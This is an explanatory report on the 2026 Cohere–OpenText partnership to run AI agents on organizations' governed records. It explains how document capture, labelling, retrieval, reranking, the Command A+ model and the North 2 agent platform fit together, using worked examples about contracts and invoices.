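# The Cohere and OpenText partnership on a Canadian agentic AI stack

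## What Cohere and OpenText announced

Cohere and OpenText are two Canadian companies that sell software to large organizations. Cohere, in Toronto, makes AI models. OpenText, in Waterloo, Ontario, makes systems that companies and governments use to keep their documents and other records. On 16 September 2026 they announced that they would combine their products so that an organization can run AI agents on its own records. An AI agent is a language model that has tools and a goal and takes several steps on its own, such as searching records, filling in a form or sending a message. The joint product is due in 2027.

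OpenText (2026) issued the press release from Montreal at 7 a.m., under the headline *OpenText, Cohere Partner to Combine Trusted Data with Agentic AI*. The same day, Michael McMillan, Cohere's vice-president for its global partner ecosystem, discussed the deal on stage at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal. The companies call the deal a "strategic partnership" to bring "trusted agentic AI to governments and regulated industries", wording that Baystreet.ca reprinted that morning in *OpenText Corporation*, a note for investors. OpenText's Toronto shares were down 15 cents at $32.78 when the note came out, a move too small to read anything into. Potter (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, reported that Cohere also announced a merger agreement with the German AI company Aleph Alpha at the conference. The merger still needs regulators' approval.

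Both companies describe the joint product as a stack, meaning layers of technology that work together. OpenText supplies what it calls the data and context layer, which consists of stored records and the labels, permissions and history an agent uses to determine what each record is and who may use it. Cohere supplies the language models and North, its platform for building and running agents inside an organization. McMillan said on stage that OpenText's customers have "massive amounts of data" and Cohere has "great agents and reasoning tools", and that the difficulty so far has been building the two together. He also said the partnership is meant to give agents access only to the right data, according to McLauchlan (2026), in *Cohere and OpenText partner on Canadian agentic AI stack for enterprises*, a report for the technology news site BetaKit.

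The intended buyers are governments, which come first, and regulated industries such as banks and insurers, all of which must answer to outside authorities for how they handle records. In an interview for TechNX's *OpenText, Cohere to bring AI to governments, regulated industries*, Shannon Bell, OpenText's chief digital officer and chief information officer, said the purpose was to help such organizations "move agentic AI from pilot to production", meaning from a limited trial to daily use. Sellers of business AI often use this phrase. Three weeks later, Cohere announced an alliance with the consulting and accounting firm PwC, also to help customers move "from pilots to production", according to the subheading of WebWire's *Cohere and PwC partner to accelerate secure enterprise AI adoption*. PwC contributes advice and knowledge of regulation, while OpenText contributes records, so buyers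 can't tell from the phrase alone what they would get from either alliance.

Reports differ slightly on when the product will arrive. McLauchlan writes "early next year", meaning early 2027. TechNX gives "in 2027" in the body of its article but "by 2027" in the subheading, which, taken literally, would mean before the end of 2026. The safe reading is 2027, with early 2027 as the more ambitious target.

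McLauchlan writes that the product will be available to OpenText's "roughly 120,000 enterprise clients", and Bell used the same figure in her interview. This is the number of organizations that already buy something from OpenText and that its salespeople can approach, not the number that have bought, ordered or tried the joint product. The figure also predates the deal. OpenText (2026), a release dated 29 May 2026 about joining an international reporting scheme for AI safety, already gave the company's customer base as more than 120,000 enterprises and governments in 180 countries, in the version Insurance-Canada.ca carried as *OpenText Among First Canadian Companies to Join OECD Global Safe AI Reporting*. e-ChannelNews puts OpenText's Canadian institutional clients at 1,600, which is a little over one percent of the total if the two counts are comparable.

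### The two companies

OpenText is about 35 years old. Its oldest business is content management, which means storing and organizing an organization's contracts, letters, case files and reports. In *OpenText Redefines Enterprise Automation And AI*, Cheryl McKinnon, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, writes that well-governed content is already rich in context because it comes with metadata (labels such as author, date and type), audit trails that record who did what to a file, workflows, permissions, folders and workspaces. She adds that OpenText sees a need for a deeper layer of information now that agents are to use the content. OpenText intends its AI Data Platform, which it presented at its annual customer event in 2025, to meet that need. Content management customers were to get the platform from mid-2026, with improvements continuing into 2027, when the product with Cohere is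 due.

OpenText had been making the commercial argument for the partnership well before September. "Trust in AI begins with the data underneath the model," its chief executive, Ayman Antoun, said in the May release. OpenText sells data management, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, though the claim may still be right. The company says its systems also handle more than 15 trillion Canadian dollars a year in trade between businesses.

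Cohere is much younger. Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded it in 2019, according to University of Toronto's *U of T partnership with Cohere sets the stage for responsible AI*, an article about the university's multi-year agreement with the company. Digital Journal's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026) says Cohere has tried to set itself apart from OpenAI and Anthropic by building models more for businesses and governments than for consumers. It also reports the news of 29 October that the Canadian government was buying a share of the company.

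Several of Cohere's products find and read documents, which helps explain why OpenText, with its very large archive business, would want Cohere as a partner. Parse extracts the content of documents, Embed and Rerank help a search find the right passages, and Compass is a search product. Cohere also sells Command, a family of models that write text. North is the platform through which an organization's employees use agents. Cohere released North 2 on 5 October 2026, less than three weeks after the announcement with OpenText, and MobileSyrup's *Cohere rolls out Enterprise AI platform North 2* (2026) mentions new cybersecurity and automation features.

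### From a language model to an agent

An ordinary office task shows what each part of such a system does. A town's purchasing clerk might get an email from the firm that cleans the town's buildings, asking whether the town will renew its contract when it ends in March.

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text in response to a request. If the clerk pastes in the email and asks for a reply, the model will write a polite one. But because the model doesn't have access to the contract, the reply will either be vague or contain made-up terms.

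Retrieval addresses this problem. Software finds the relevant passages in the organization's records and gives them to the model along with the clerk's question. Given the renewal clause, the model can write that the town must give 90 days' notice. But the answer depends on the search finding the right document. Suppose the archive holds an early draft of the contract with a 30-day notice period, the signed version with 90 days, and a later amendment that changes the figure to 120. All three look relevant. If the search returns the draft, the model will write a fluent letter with the wrong date, and a reader won't be able to detect the error from the letter alone.

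So far the system has only answered a question. An agent would take on the job itself, given a goal such as "handle this renewal". It might look up the contract, work out the deadline, check whether next year's budget has money for cleaning, fill in the renewal form and draft the reply, with the result of each step determining the next. Orchestration software manages this process by splitting the task into steps, calling models and tools in sequence, and bringing in a person where approval is needed. In the clerk's case, it should wait for a manager's approval before sending the reply, because an email that commits the town to another year of cleaning is hard to take back. North handles orchestration in the joint product.

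Even for this small job, the contract is in the archive, the budget is in the finance system, and the correspondence is in the mail program. A connector is software that lets the agent platform read from one of these programs, and sometimes act in it. Constellation Research's *Cohere North generally available* lists North's connections to Gmail, Slack, Salesforce, Outlook and SharePoint.

If five agent platforms each need their own link to twenty office programs, developers have to write and maintain 100 connectors. A shared standard reduces this to 25 pieces of software, one for each platform and one for each program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard of this kind that agents use to connect to outside data sources and tools. The software that connects a data source or tool to agents through MCP is called an MCP server. According to Constellation Research, North can work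 with any MCP server.

A connector can fetch the cleaning contract, but that does not show which of the three versions is in force or what the clerk is allowed to read. The same archive may hold the town lawyer's notes on a dispute with the cleaning firm, and if the clerk is not allowed to open them, the clerk's agent should not be able to either. The records therefore need labels, version histories and permissions, which the system has to respect at every step. OpenText's half of the product is supposed to provide these. A town without a reliable record of which contract is in force would presumably have to determine that first, whoever supplied the agent.

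### Terms still to be disclosed

Coverage of the deal gives no price, no named customer and no account of how the companies will share revenue. It also does not specify where the product will run, whether either company has promised the other exclusivity, or what technical interface will connect the two halves.

The interface matters most for judging how much is new. McLauchlan writes that North and Cohere's models "will connect to" OpenText's layer, which could involve very different amounts of engineering. With the least engineering, OpenText would offer its records through an MCP server and North would use it like any other. A customer could then expect to connect a competing agent platform in much the same way, and the partnership would consist largely of joint selling and support. With the most, the companies would build OpenText's permissions and version histories into the way North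 searches and plans, so that the agent in the town's office never receives the superseded draft. This would take longer and be harder to copy. McMillan's question on stage, "How do you build that together?", was partly rhetorical, but it suggests that a good part of the building was still to come in September.

The partnership seems unlikely to be exclusive, since both companies have been signing other partners. In November 2025 OpenText announced a deeper partnership with Google that covers AI and sovereign cloud services, meaning hosted computing that a country or customer can keep under its own control. OpenText also has its own agents, called Aviator, and it promised "integrations at multiple layers with strategic partners" when it presented the AI Data Platform (OpenText, 2025). Cohere has a similar arrangement with the German software company SAP. In February 2026 SAP announced a plan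 to put North's agents into its sovereign cloud in Canada, where customers run the software for their finances, purchasing and other core operations (SAP, 2026). That plan is also aimed at the public sector and regulated companies. A Canadian ministry might therefore come to use North through OpenText, through SAP or on PwC's advice.

The companies have described who will handle data, models and orchestration, but not who will supply the computers that a complete stack also needs. Each company has an option that could meet this need. OpenText and the telecommunications company TELUS have launched a Canadian Sovereign Cloud, with the promise, reported by e-ChannelNews, that every application, dataset, computation and network operation will stay within Canada's borders. Cohere offers private deployments, either on a customer's own machines or in an isolated part of a commercial cloud, and North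 can run privately on as few as two GPUs, the specialized chips that do the computing for AI models. Either option would suit a cautious government buyer. No report ties the joint product to one of them, and until the companies choose or say that customers can, buyers cannot tell whose hardware the product will depend on or which country's laws will apply to it.

As of early December 2026, news searches under both companies' names found nothing about the joint product after McLauchlan's report of 18 September, including any release, pilot or customer. This is only weak evidence of trouble, because companies often run first trials without publicity and the earlier of the two target dates was still some weeks away.

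## How OpenText prepares company data for AI agents

OpenText's oldest business is enterprise content management software, which stores files like a shared drive but also records what each file is, who has changed it, who may open it and when the organization may destroy it. OpenText's two main content management systems are Content Management, formerly called Extended ECM, and Documentum, which it acquired.

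People who work with a company's archive make up for many of its faults. The buyer who negotiated a contract remembers that it was later amended and knows which colleague has the amendment. An agent has only what its search returns, and the files it searches are often disorganized. OpenText's vice-president of product marketing points out in a post about the company's spring release that companies keep documents in several systems at once, including old archives and heavily customized software on their own premises (Sterrett (2026), in *Modernize your content foundation for the agentic AI era*). Six people who receive the same attachment may save six copies. Drafts are stored alongside signed versions, and scanned documents have names like "scan0047.pdf".

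Estimates of the size of the problem tend to come from firms that sell products to address it. Faranani DocTec, a South African reseller of OpenText's products, estimates that up to 80 percent of the data companies hold is unstructured, such as free text and images rather than database rows. It counts 70 percent of that as "dark", including redundant, obsolete and trivial files, according to ITWeb's *AI adoption starts with content governance, not algorithms* (2026). Together, the two figures would mean that more than half of all company data is dark, though I would not rely on the exact number, especially given the "up to".

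### One contract, from arrival to use

Suppose a hospital signs a contract in 2022 for surgical gloves at $40 a case, with payment due in 30 days and an end date of December 2025. A 2024 amendment raises the price to $44. A 2025 amendment extends the contract to December 2028 and gives the hospital 45 days to pay. Neither amendment repeats the terms it leaves unchanged. In 2026, an agent checking the supplier's invoices needs the price from the 2024 amendment, the payment period and end date from the 2025 amendment, and everything else from the original contract.

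Capture brings a document into the system. The 2025 amendment arrives as an email attachment, and capture should save it in the archive with an identifier, an arrival date and a note of its origin. If the purchasing manager leaves it in her mailbox, the agent will treat the contract as expired. Better search won't help, because nothing in the archive shows that the amendment is missing.

The 2024 amendment is a scan of a signed paper copy, so the computer has only a picture of it. Text extraction turns the picture into characters that software can search, ideally with the rows and columns of the price table intact. If the software reads $44 as $49, the agent will let the supplier overcharge by up to $5 a case. According to Sterrett, OpenText's Capture product now uses language models on handwriting, poor scans and dense tables, which older software often reads badly. This probably helps on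 the whole, but a language model can fill a smudged cell with a plausible number where older software would have left obviously garbled text.

Next, the system uses the extracted text to label each file with the supplier, contract number, document type, effective date and the document it amends. OpenText's press release introducing its AI Data Platform (2025) also lists tags for data lineage (the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since), data rights and retention. Employees used to type in most labels by hand. According to OpenText's *Delivering Contextual AI* (2025), release 25.4 of its software, from October 2025, can tag documents automatically based on their business context. But a wrong or missing label can hide a document. If the software files the 2024 amendment under "correspondence", a search for contracts with the glove supplier will miss it, and the agent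 will check invoices against a price of $40 and dispute every correct one.

Version and retention rules then determine which copy counts and how long the hospital keeps it. The system takes in the labeled file and the hospital's rules, marks one copy as final and sets a date for destruction. Amendments need special care here. The three signed documents are not versions of one another, and a system that treated the 2025 amendment as the newest version of the contract would hide the original, where most of the terms are. Retention can go wrong in a similar way. If the hospital's rule is to keep contracts for seven years after they end, and the system counts from the original end date, it will destroy the 2022 contract in December 2032, three years too early. (A legal hold, which suspends destruction during a lawsuit, would prevent this only if someone had set one.)

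Indexing turns the text and labels into a structure that software can search quickly, by exact words or by meaning. OpenText also builds a knowledge graph, a map of how things relate, which could link the supplier to its contract, both amendments and its invoices. An index that lags behind the archive leaves out the newest amendment, which often matters most. Six duplicate copies of the original contract can also fill the top six search results and push both amendments off the list.

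In the last step, delivery, the system takes a request and the identity of the person making it, and returns passages that person may read, with their labels and sources. If the labels are lost on the way, the agent receives the sentence "Payment is due within 30 days", which is quoted accurately from a signed contract but is out of date. Release 26.2 shows citations to the source documents when people use OpenText's assistant inside Microsoft Copilot, so a careful reader can at least see that the answer came from the 2022 contract.

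Small error rates add up over these steps. Suppose each of the six works correctly for 98 percent of documents, a figure I made up for illustration, and failures are independent. About 89 percent of documents would then get through all six, but the hospital needs three documents to be right at once, and the chance of that is only about 70 percent. A trial on questions with single-document answers could therefore make an archive look much readier than it is. New documents also keep arriving after the trial. Shannon Bell, who was OpenText's chief product and technology officer by October 2026, calls data readiness an ongoing discipline with no finish line, according to ChannelBuzz.ca's *Why OpenText’s AI chief says the human element is the biggest lesson* (2026).

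### The AI Data Platform, Aviator and Aviator Studio

With its AI Data Platform, OpenText is trying to give all its products a common base for this work. According to McKinnon, the platform includes the knowledge graph, links to business applications such as SAP's, data governance, a control plane (a central place to manage agents) and Knowledge Discovery. Knowledge Discovery takes in data and tags it automatically. The analyst firm Keypoint Intelligence describes the result as reusable "data products", prepared sets of data that agents can use. OpenText acquired the technology behind Knowledge Discovery when it bought the British software company Micro Focus in 2023, according to TechTarget's *OpenText's agentic AI glow-up*.

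OpenText wants to cover documents, machine-generated data such as network logs, and data that companies exchange when they trade. At the hospital, an agent could then compare the glove invoices with delivery messages as well as the contract. In CRN's *5 Big AI Announcements At OpenText World 2025*, Savinay Berry, who held Bell's post when OpenText announced the platform, explained why the company needed it. He said OpenText had kept customers' data compliant and secure for 30 years, but "we didn't really bring it to life for them".

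Content Aviator is the OpenText Aviator agent that works on documents. When it came out in October 2023, it could search, summarize, translate and draft. Since release 26.2, according to OpenText (2026), the company's running list of new features, it can also edit metadata, change permissions, classify records, set legal holds, start workflows and create workspaces, which gather the documents and data on one matter, such as a supplier. Handing over these chores is useful, but it also lets an agent change the labels that other agents will rely on, so one misclassified amendment can cause wrong answers for years.

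Customers use Aviator Studio to build their own agents. OpenText presented it in November 2025 at the same event as the AI Data Platform. OpenText's undated *Innovations and Product Roadmap* lists it in an overview of releases 25.2 to 26.4.

The November 2025 announcements covered both finished products and plans for the next 18 months, up to release 27.2 (the second release of 2027). The table compares those plans with what OpenText has since described as available.

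| Product | Plan in November 2025 | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content Aviator | On-premises version and a basic tier at no extra fee from 26.1 | Packaged installer for customers' own data centers arrived in 25.4; 26.1 added access from Microsoft Copilot |
| AI Data Platform for Content Management | From 26.2 in mid-2026, with improvements into 2027 | Knowledge graph and record-handling agents arrived in 26.2, though the feature list doesn't use the platform's name |
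| Aviator Studio | Mid-2026 for Content Aviator customers | OpenText promotes and demonstrates it, but the Content Aviator feature list through 26.2 doesn't include it |
| OT MIGRATE, tools for moving to the cloud | 26.2 | 26.2 brought tools that assess how hard a move to a private cloud would be |

Content Aviator has kept to its schedule fairly well. The status of Aviator Studio is less clear. An OpenText events page presents it as a tool to build, test and deploy agents, which suggests a working product, but neither the page nor the feature list gives a release date. OpenText has since reached release 26.4 for Documentum, with further AI tools and new licensing terms, according to Insider's *OpenText released version 26.4 for its Fax and Documentum platforms* (2026). If releases continue at the same pace, 27.2 will arrive around the middle of 2027. Cohere and OpenText could therefore release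 their joint product before parts of the underlying platform are finished.

Many customers can't use the new features yet. Those on older versions of Content Management or Documentum have to upgrade first, McKinnon writes, so an unknown number of the 120,000 clients that OpenText cites for the Cohere product would need a migration project before they could use it. It is less clear where customers have to keep their data. TechTarget reported in November 2025 that OpenText had to persuade customers with private systems to move their data into its public cloud before AI could use it. But release 25.4, which had come out the month before, let customers run Content Aviator in their own data centers with a model from Meta. Most likely, the basic assistant works on-premises while OpenText builds its fuller platform for the cloud first. A ministry that can't use a public cloud should ask which functions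 it would lose.

### What OpenText means by context

OpenText has changed how it describes itself as the market has changed. An undated profile on the World Economic Forum's website calls it a leader in "enterprise information management". In November 2025 the company used the phrase "secure information management for AI". The September 2026 release about Cohere calls OpenText a leader in "data management and context for enterprise AI".

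OpenText uses "context" to mean what an agent has to know about a record and the task at hand to use the record properly. Most of this is long-standing records management. Someone who ran a government archive 20 years ago would recognize labels, version histories, retention schedules, permissions, audit trails and workspaces, and would have had software for them. OpenText partly acknowledges this continuity in its slogan that customers can move from "Content in Context" to "AI in Context". *Practical Enterprise AI* (Berry, 2025) uses the slogan as a heading for the content management plans.

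The newer parts are automatic tagging with language models, the current version of the knowledge graph, and a way to pass records and their labels to other companies' agents. For this last purpose, OpenText's 26.2 release supports the Model Context Protocol, along with agent-to-agent standards that let one company's agent hand work to another's.

I don't think the new name makes the old functions less valuable. The agent in the glove example depends mostly on capture, labels and retention, and would fail without them however good its model was. The name does affect what a customer should expect to pay for. A hospital that has kept its contracts in order for years already has most of its "context" and mainly needs a way to deliver it to agents. A hospital with disordered contracts will need people to decide which amendments are in force, and software can only partly help with that. OpenText's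 smaller rival Hyland offers a similar context layer, and Forrester's *Hyland CommunityLive 2026* warns that Hyland's advantage will shrink once larger suites include governed context as a default feature.

Even good context doesn't guarantee a correct answer, a limit that OpenText's marketing tends to leave out. Andrew Cornwall, whose comments appear in the same Forrester collection as McKinnon's, had the impression that OpenText believes AI can be completely correct with enough context. He doubts this because language models will always have some probability of making things up. The hospital's agent could receive all three documents with perfect labels and still combine the terms wrongly.

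### Aviator beside North

Before the partnership, OpenText already had its own agent builder, Aviator Studio, which overlaps heavily with Cohere's North. OpenText describes Aviator Studio as a platform to build, govern and connect agents, with or without programming. It can make several agents work together, and it has a "model broker", presumably a component that lets agents use different language models. Bell Canada planned to use North to let employees create and manage agents, according to BetaKit's *Cohere to access Canadian AI infrastructure and new clients through partnership*, and the University of Toronto expects North to coordinate complex tasks across different systems.

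The hospital could therefore build its invoice checker in either product. It may not need to build one, because OpenText's invoice software already works with SAP's assistant, Joule, to validate payment terms and flag exceptions.

The simplest way to combine the two would be for an employee to give North the task and for North to get the contract terms through Content Aviator. OpenText already works this way with Microsoft Copilot, Salesforce's Agentforce and Google's Gemini Enterprise, whose users can reach Content Aviator without leaving those programs. This arrangement would also fit McLauchlan's description of the deal. If OpenText's "support" for MCP includes a server for its records, North could probably have made a basic connection before the companies announced the deal.

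Aviator could also run on Cohere's models, in which case the customer might not need North. OpenText says that Aviator works with any model, including one the customer brings, although Cornwall heard at the company's 2025 event that OpenText would have to validate such a model before the customer could use it. In its feature list through 26.2, OpenText names models from Amazon, OpenAI and Meta but none from Cohere, so official support for Cohere's Command models would be new, and adding it would probably take fairly little work.

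The companies may instead divide the work, with Aviator handling tasks inside the archive, such as legal holds, and North handling tasks that cross several systems. This seems sensible to me, but customers would then have two places to set rules and two sets of logs. If a North agent sent an Aviator agent a request to change the end date on the glove contract, the hospital would need to know which product pauses for a manager's approval and which log an auditor should read.

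OpenText's marketing doesn't suggest that it has given up the coordinating role. In May, Sterrett called its content platforms the "trusted orchestration layer" that connects other AI systems. On 30 October, six weeks after the announcement with Cohere, an OpenText director argued in the company-sponsored article *Centralise control of AI with a platform approach* (Burrows, 2026) that such a platform should be the control plane for all of an organization's agents, including those from other suppliers. That same month, OpenText offered a lab at its customer event on building agents for Content Management. Large companies often sell products that compete with their partners', so this needn't mean the partnership is in trouble. But a customer who wants North to coordinate its agents should get the division of roles in writing, because OpenText's salespeople will also have Aviator Studio to sell.

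## How Cohere's models and its North platform carry out a task

Suppose the hospital with the glove contract uses North to check its supplier's invoices. Before the agent can check an invoice, it has to find the current terms in the hospital's records. Cohere's Parse, Embed and Rerank models each handle part of this search, and its language model, Command A+, writes the answer. North runs the whole process, including any follow-up, such as a letter to the supplier.

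### From a scanned page to a cited answer

Parse 5, which Cohere released in August 2026, converts an image of a page into text in reading order. It keeps the rows and columns of tables and records where each table or image sits on the page, so an agent can later point a person to the right spot. The model is small, with 2.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that take up about 4.6 gigabytes (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere Parse 5 loses the benchmark on points*). It works well in nine languages, including English and French, and less accurately in others.

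Cohere reports that Parse 5 scores 79.2 on ParseBench, which compares parsers' output with business pages that people have checked. Specialized products such as Mistral OCR 4 (74.5) score lower, and large general models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (84.4) score higher. Cohere left two of the benchmark's dimensions, layout and charts, out of these averages because Parse describes charts in words and doesn't extract their numbers. If the glove supplier sends its price history as a bar chart, the agent may learn that prices rose but not by how much.

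The main argument for Parse is its price. Cohere's *Introducing Parse* (2026) lists it at $1.50 per 1,000 pages, so the hospital could process ten million pages for $15,000. Stephanie Walter, an analyst at HyperFRAME Research, told Kerner that better models later in the process can't recover a table or heading that the parser has lost. She advises buyers to test parsers on their own hardest documents, which for the hospital would include the scanned 2024 amendment. OpenText's Capture does much the same job as Parse, and neither company has said which product the joint offering will use.

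The next step turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An embedding model learns to produce similar lists for passages about similar things, so a question about paying a supplier can find a clause about "settlement of invoices". Each list works like an arrow, and search software can measure how closely two arrows point in the same direction. A common measure is cosine similarity:

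cos(q, d) = q·d / (|q||d|)

Here q and d are the arrows for the question and a passage, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. To get q·d, the software multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The answer is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Say the clerk asks, "How long do we have to pay glove invoices since the 2025 amendment?", and the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6). The archive holds two relevant passages:

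- The 2022 contract: "The Hospital shall pay each invoice within 30 days." Its embedding is (0.6, 0.8).
- The 2025 amendment: "This amendment extends the Agreement to December 2028. In clause 7, 45 days replaces 30 days." Its embedding is (1, 0).

All three arrows have length 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1. The contract scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The amendment scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80. The search therefore ranks the contract's out-of-date clause first.

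I made up these embeddings, but the problem is real. The embedding model processed the amendment before anyone asked a question, and had to fit its two subjects, the end date and the payment period, into one arrow. The old clause is only about payment, so its arrow lies closer to the arrow for a question about payment.

Cohere released its current embedding models, Embed 5 Pro and the cheaper Embed 5 Fast, in September 2026. According to Cohere's *Introducing Embed 5* (2026), they cover more than 100 languages and accept images as well as text. Their embeddings are compatible, so the hospital could process its archive once with Pro and use Fast for each day's questions. Cohere says Pro had the highest average score of any model it tested. Customers can also save storage by shortening the embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and using fewer bytes for each number. An archive of 100 million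 passages would need 400 gigabytes with 1,000 four-byte numbers per passage. With 250 one-byte numbers per passage, it would need 25 gigabytes, but the results would be somewhat less accurate.

The first search compares the question's embedding with those in the archive and returns perhaps 100 candidates. It often includes a keyword search too, because embeddings are poor at matching exact strings such as a contract number. If the 2025 amendment isn't among the candidates, no later step will retrieve it.

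A reranker then takes the question together with each candidate passage, as a single text, and scores how well the passage answers the question. It can connect "since the 2025 amendment" with a passage that begins "This amendment", and "how long" with "45 days". It might give the amendment 0.9 and the old clause 0.4, which reverses their order. But if the clerk had asked only "How long do we have to pay glove invoices?", the reranker would have little basis in the wording for scoring the amendment higher. It would need one of OpenText's labels to show which document is in force.

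Rerankers are too expensive to run on a whole archive for every question. Rerank 5 Pro costs $0.05 per million tokens (words or parts of words), according to *Cohere 推出 Rerank 5 重排模型*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews (李, 2026). If each passage has 400 tokens, reranking 100 candidate passages costs a fifth of a cent per question, while reranking ten million would cost $200.

Rerank 5 came out on 21 October 2026, along with Pro and Fast versions. 李 reports that Pro came first on 39 of 46 test datasets and scored 82.2 on BRIGHT, a set of searches that require reasoning, which is 12.4 points more than its predecessor. Two changes matter for the hospital. The score now approximates the probability that a passage is useful, so the software can discard everything below about 0.5 and, if nothing is left, notify the clerk that the archive has no answer. A function called Context Focus also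 returns the relevant passages within a document, such as clause 7 of a 40-page contract, so the language model has less to process.

In a test of agents that search for answers, the new method used up to 41 percent fewer tokens than plain keyword search and raised accuracy from 39 to 52 percent. The agents still got almost half the questions wrong, though these may well have been harder than the clerk's.

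Finally, Command A+ writes an answer using the question and the best passages. If a developer turns citations on, the model marks each part of the answer that a source supports and adds the number of the matching search result. The clerk could then click on "45 days" and see the amendment. The model generates these marks with the rest of its text, so a citation can be wrong too.

### Command A+

Cohere released Command A+ on 20 May 2026 under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone download the model, change it and use it commercially. The model accepts text and images and can call tools. Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) lists 218 billion parameters, of which 25 billion are active at any one time.

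The gap between the two numbers comes from a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary language model, every parameter helps produce every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Command A+ has 128 experts. The router picks eight, and one more expert works on every token, according to Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*, the technical description that accompanies the download. The router learns during training which experts to use, and they don't usually correspond to subjects such as law or medicine.

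This design reduces calculation but not memory use, because the next token may need different experts and all 218 billion parameters have to stay loaded in memory. At two bytes each, they take up 436 gigabytes. For this version, Cohere Labs lists eight Nvidia H100 chips, which typically have 80 gigabytes each. Cohere recommends a compressed version that stores the experts at half a byte per parameter and runs on two H100s or one of the newer B200s.

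This kind of compression can harm models that reason at length, because small errors build up over thousands of tokens. Cohere kept the part of the model that relates tokens to one another at full precision and trained the compressed model to imitate the original. Cohere reports negligible differences in quality. A single B200 or two H100s is the minimum for running the model, and a hospital with hundreds of employees using agents at once would probably need more.

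The model supports 48 languages, up from 23 for most of its predecessors. They include English and French but not Inuktitut, an omission that matters for the government of Nunavut. Cohere says the model's knowledge ends on 1 April 2025. That cutoff hardly matters for questions about the hospital's own records, since the model never saw them in training.

Cohere's published scores mostly compare Command A+ with its predecessor, Command A Reasoning. On τ²-Bench Telecom, where an agent uses tools to help simulated phone customers, the score rose from 37 to 85 percent. On a set of hard command-line tasks, it rose from 3 to 25 percent.

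A less prominent test is closer to what the joint product will have to do. Cohere asked Command A+ business questions whose answers were in cloud file systems that North reached through MCP. LLM Stats' *Cohere Agentic Question Answering* lists the score as 65 percent. Cohere designed the test and had another language model grade the answers. The score might be higher with OpenText's better-labeled records or lower with a messier archive.

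Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on many models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. Command A+ scored 37 at its release, level with Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku, according to the company's *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026). An older listing in Portuguese, *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Command A+*, shows 13, and a newer one, *Command A+*, shows 6. The scores fell because Artificial Analysis changed the tests and made them harder, not because the model got worse, so the 37 in Cohere's marketing isn't comparable with a recent score for another model.

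A score of 6 is low compared with current models. The median for open models of similar size is 23. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, a score of 65 in its listing *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The scores of 6 and 65 are probably from the same version of the index, since the listings are only weeks apart.

How much the low score matters depends on the job. Artificial Analysis' *Cohere* lists the nine tests in version 5.0.1 of its index, and about half of them cover advanced science or programming, which an agent doesn't need for checking invoices. But the index also tests office work with agents, work in business software and reasoning about professional documents. Those are North's main uses, so irrelevant tests can't explain the low score.

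The model does have two strengths that suit it to this work. It is fast, taking 3.5 minutes per task against a median of 13.5 for similar models. It also made up answers less often than any other model on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test in May. It answered only 9 percent of the questions correctly, but of the rest, it got just 14 percent wrong and declined to answer the others. In a system that supplies the facts from an archive, it may be safer than a model that gives more correct answers but also makes up more.

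### What changed in North 2

A language model can only produce text. To search an archive, it writes a request that names a tool and the values to use, such as "search contracts" and a supplier's name. Other software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then writes either another request or its answer. Software called the harness manages this loop. NVIDIA's *Six Agent Harness Capabilities for Higher Model Performance* claims that changing only the harness can shift a model's benchmark scores by double digits.

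In the invoice job, the harness would pass the model an invoice for 100 cases of gloves at $49 each. The model would request the contract documents, find the $44 price in the 2024 amendment and calculate a $500 overcharge. It would then draft a letter to the supplier, and the harness would pause until the purchasing manager approved it.

North 2 has a rebuilt harness. Cohere has published little about its design, but a job advertisement on the University of Toronto's startup job board lists the parts a new product manager would look after, including the loop, a sandbox (an isolated space where an agent can run code) and sub-agents that take on parts of a task.

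Much of the advertised work concerns the limit on how much text a model can take in at once, which is 128,000 tokens for Command A+. If the hospital connected 200 tools and each description took 400 tokens, the descriptions would fill 80,000 tokens before the agent read any invoices. The advertised remedies are to show the model tools only as it needs them, summarize earlier steps and move large files into separate storage. But if a summary keeps "found the payment terms" and drops "45 days", the agent might have to search again or guess.

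*Cohere's North 2 puts AI agents on a budget* (Kerner, 2026) and *Cohere unveils North 2 AI agent platform with rebuilt orchestration* (Riley, 2026) describe the other additions. Memory lets an agent keep information between sessions. Skills are reusable procedures that any agent can call, such as comparing an invoice with a contract. Libraries hold documents that agents across the organization share. The table compares North 2 with the version that became generally available in August 2025, using descriptions of the earlier version from *Cohere launches its North AI productivity platform into general availability* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) and Constellation Research.

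| Function | August 2025 | North 2, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with several steps | Groups of agents automate routine chores | Rebuilt harness, templates and a drag-and-drop workflow builder |
| Human sign-off | Administrators could require it for important actions | Autonomy policies send critical decisions to a person |
| Sharing | Customizable agents | Agents, skills and libraries for the whole organization |
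| Output | Documents, charts and reports | Also slide decks, dashboards and small apps |
| Connectors | Gmail, Slack, Salesforce, Outlook, SharePoint and any MCP server | Library now covers GitHub and OneDrive; financial data services planned |
| Models | A variant of Cohere's Command | Cohere's models or the customer's own |
| Spending | No caps in the launch coverage | Limits for users and groups, a cap for the organization, and alerts |

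Some of these functions are less new than the release suggests. BetaKit's *Cohere pitches security and productivity with general release of North* reports that the 2025 version already asked users to approve actions such as sending an email. Cohere was testing a memory system in North by May 2026, when Command A+ scored 54 percent on a test of using information from an earlier session. Paul Teyssier, Cohere's vice-president for AI products, told Kerner that context now lasts longer but gave no figure.

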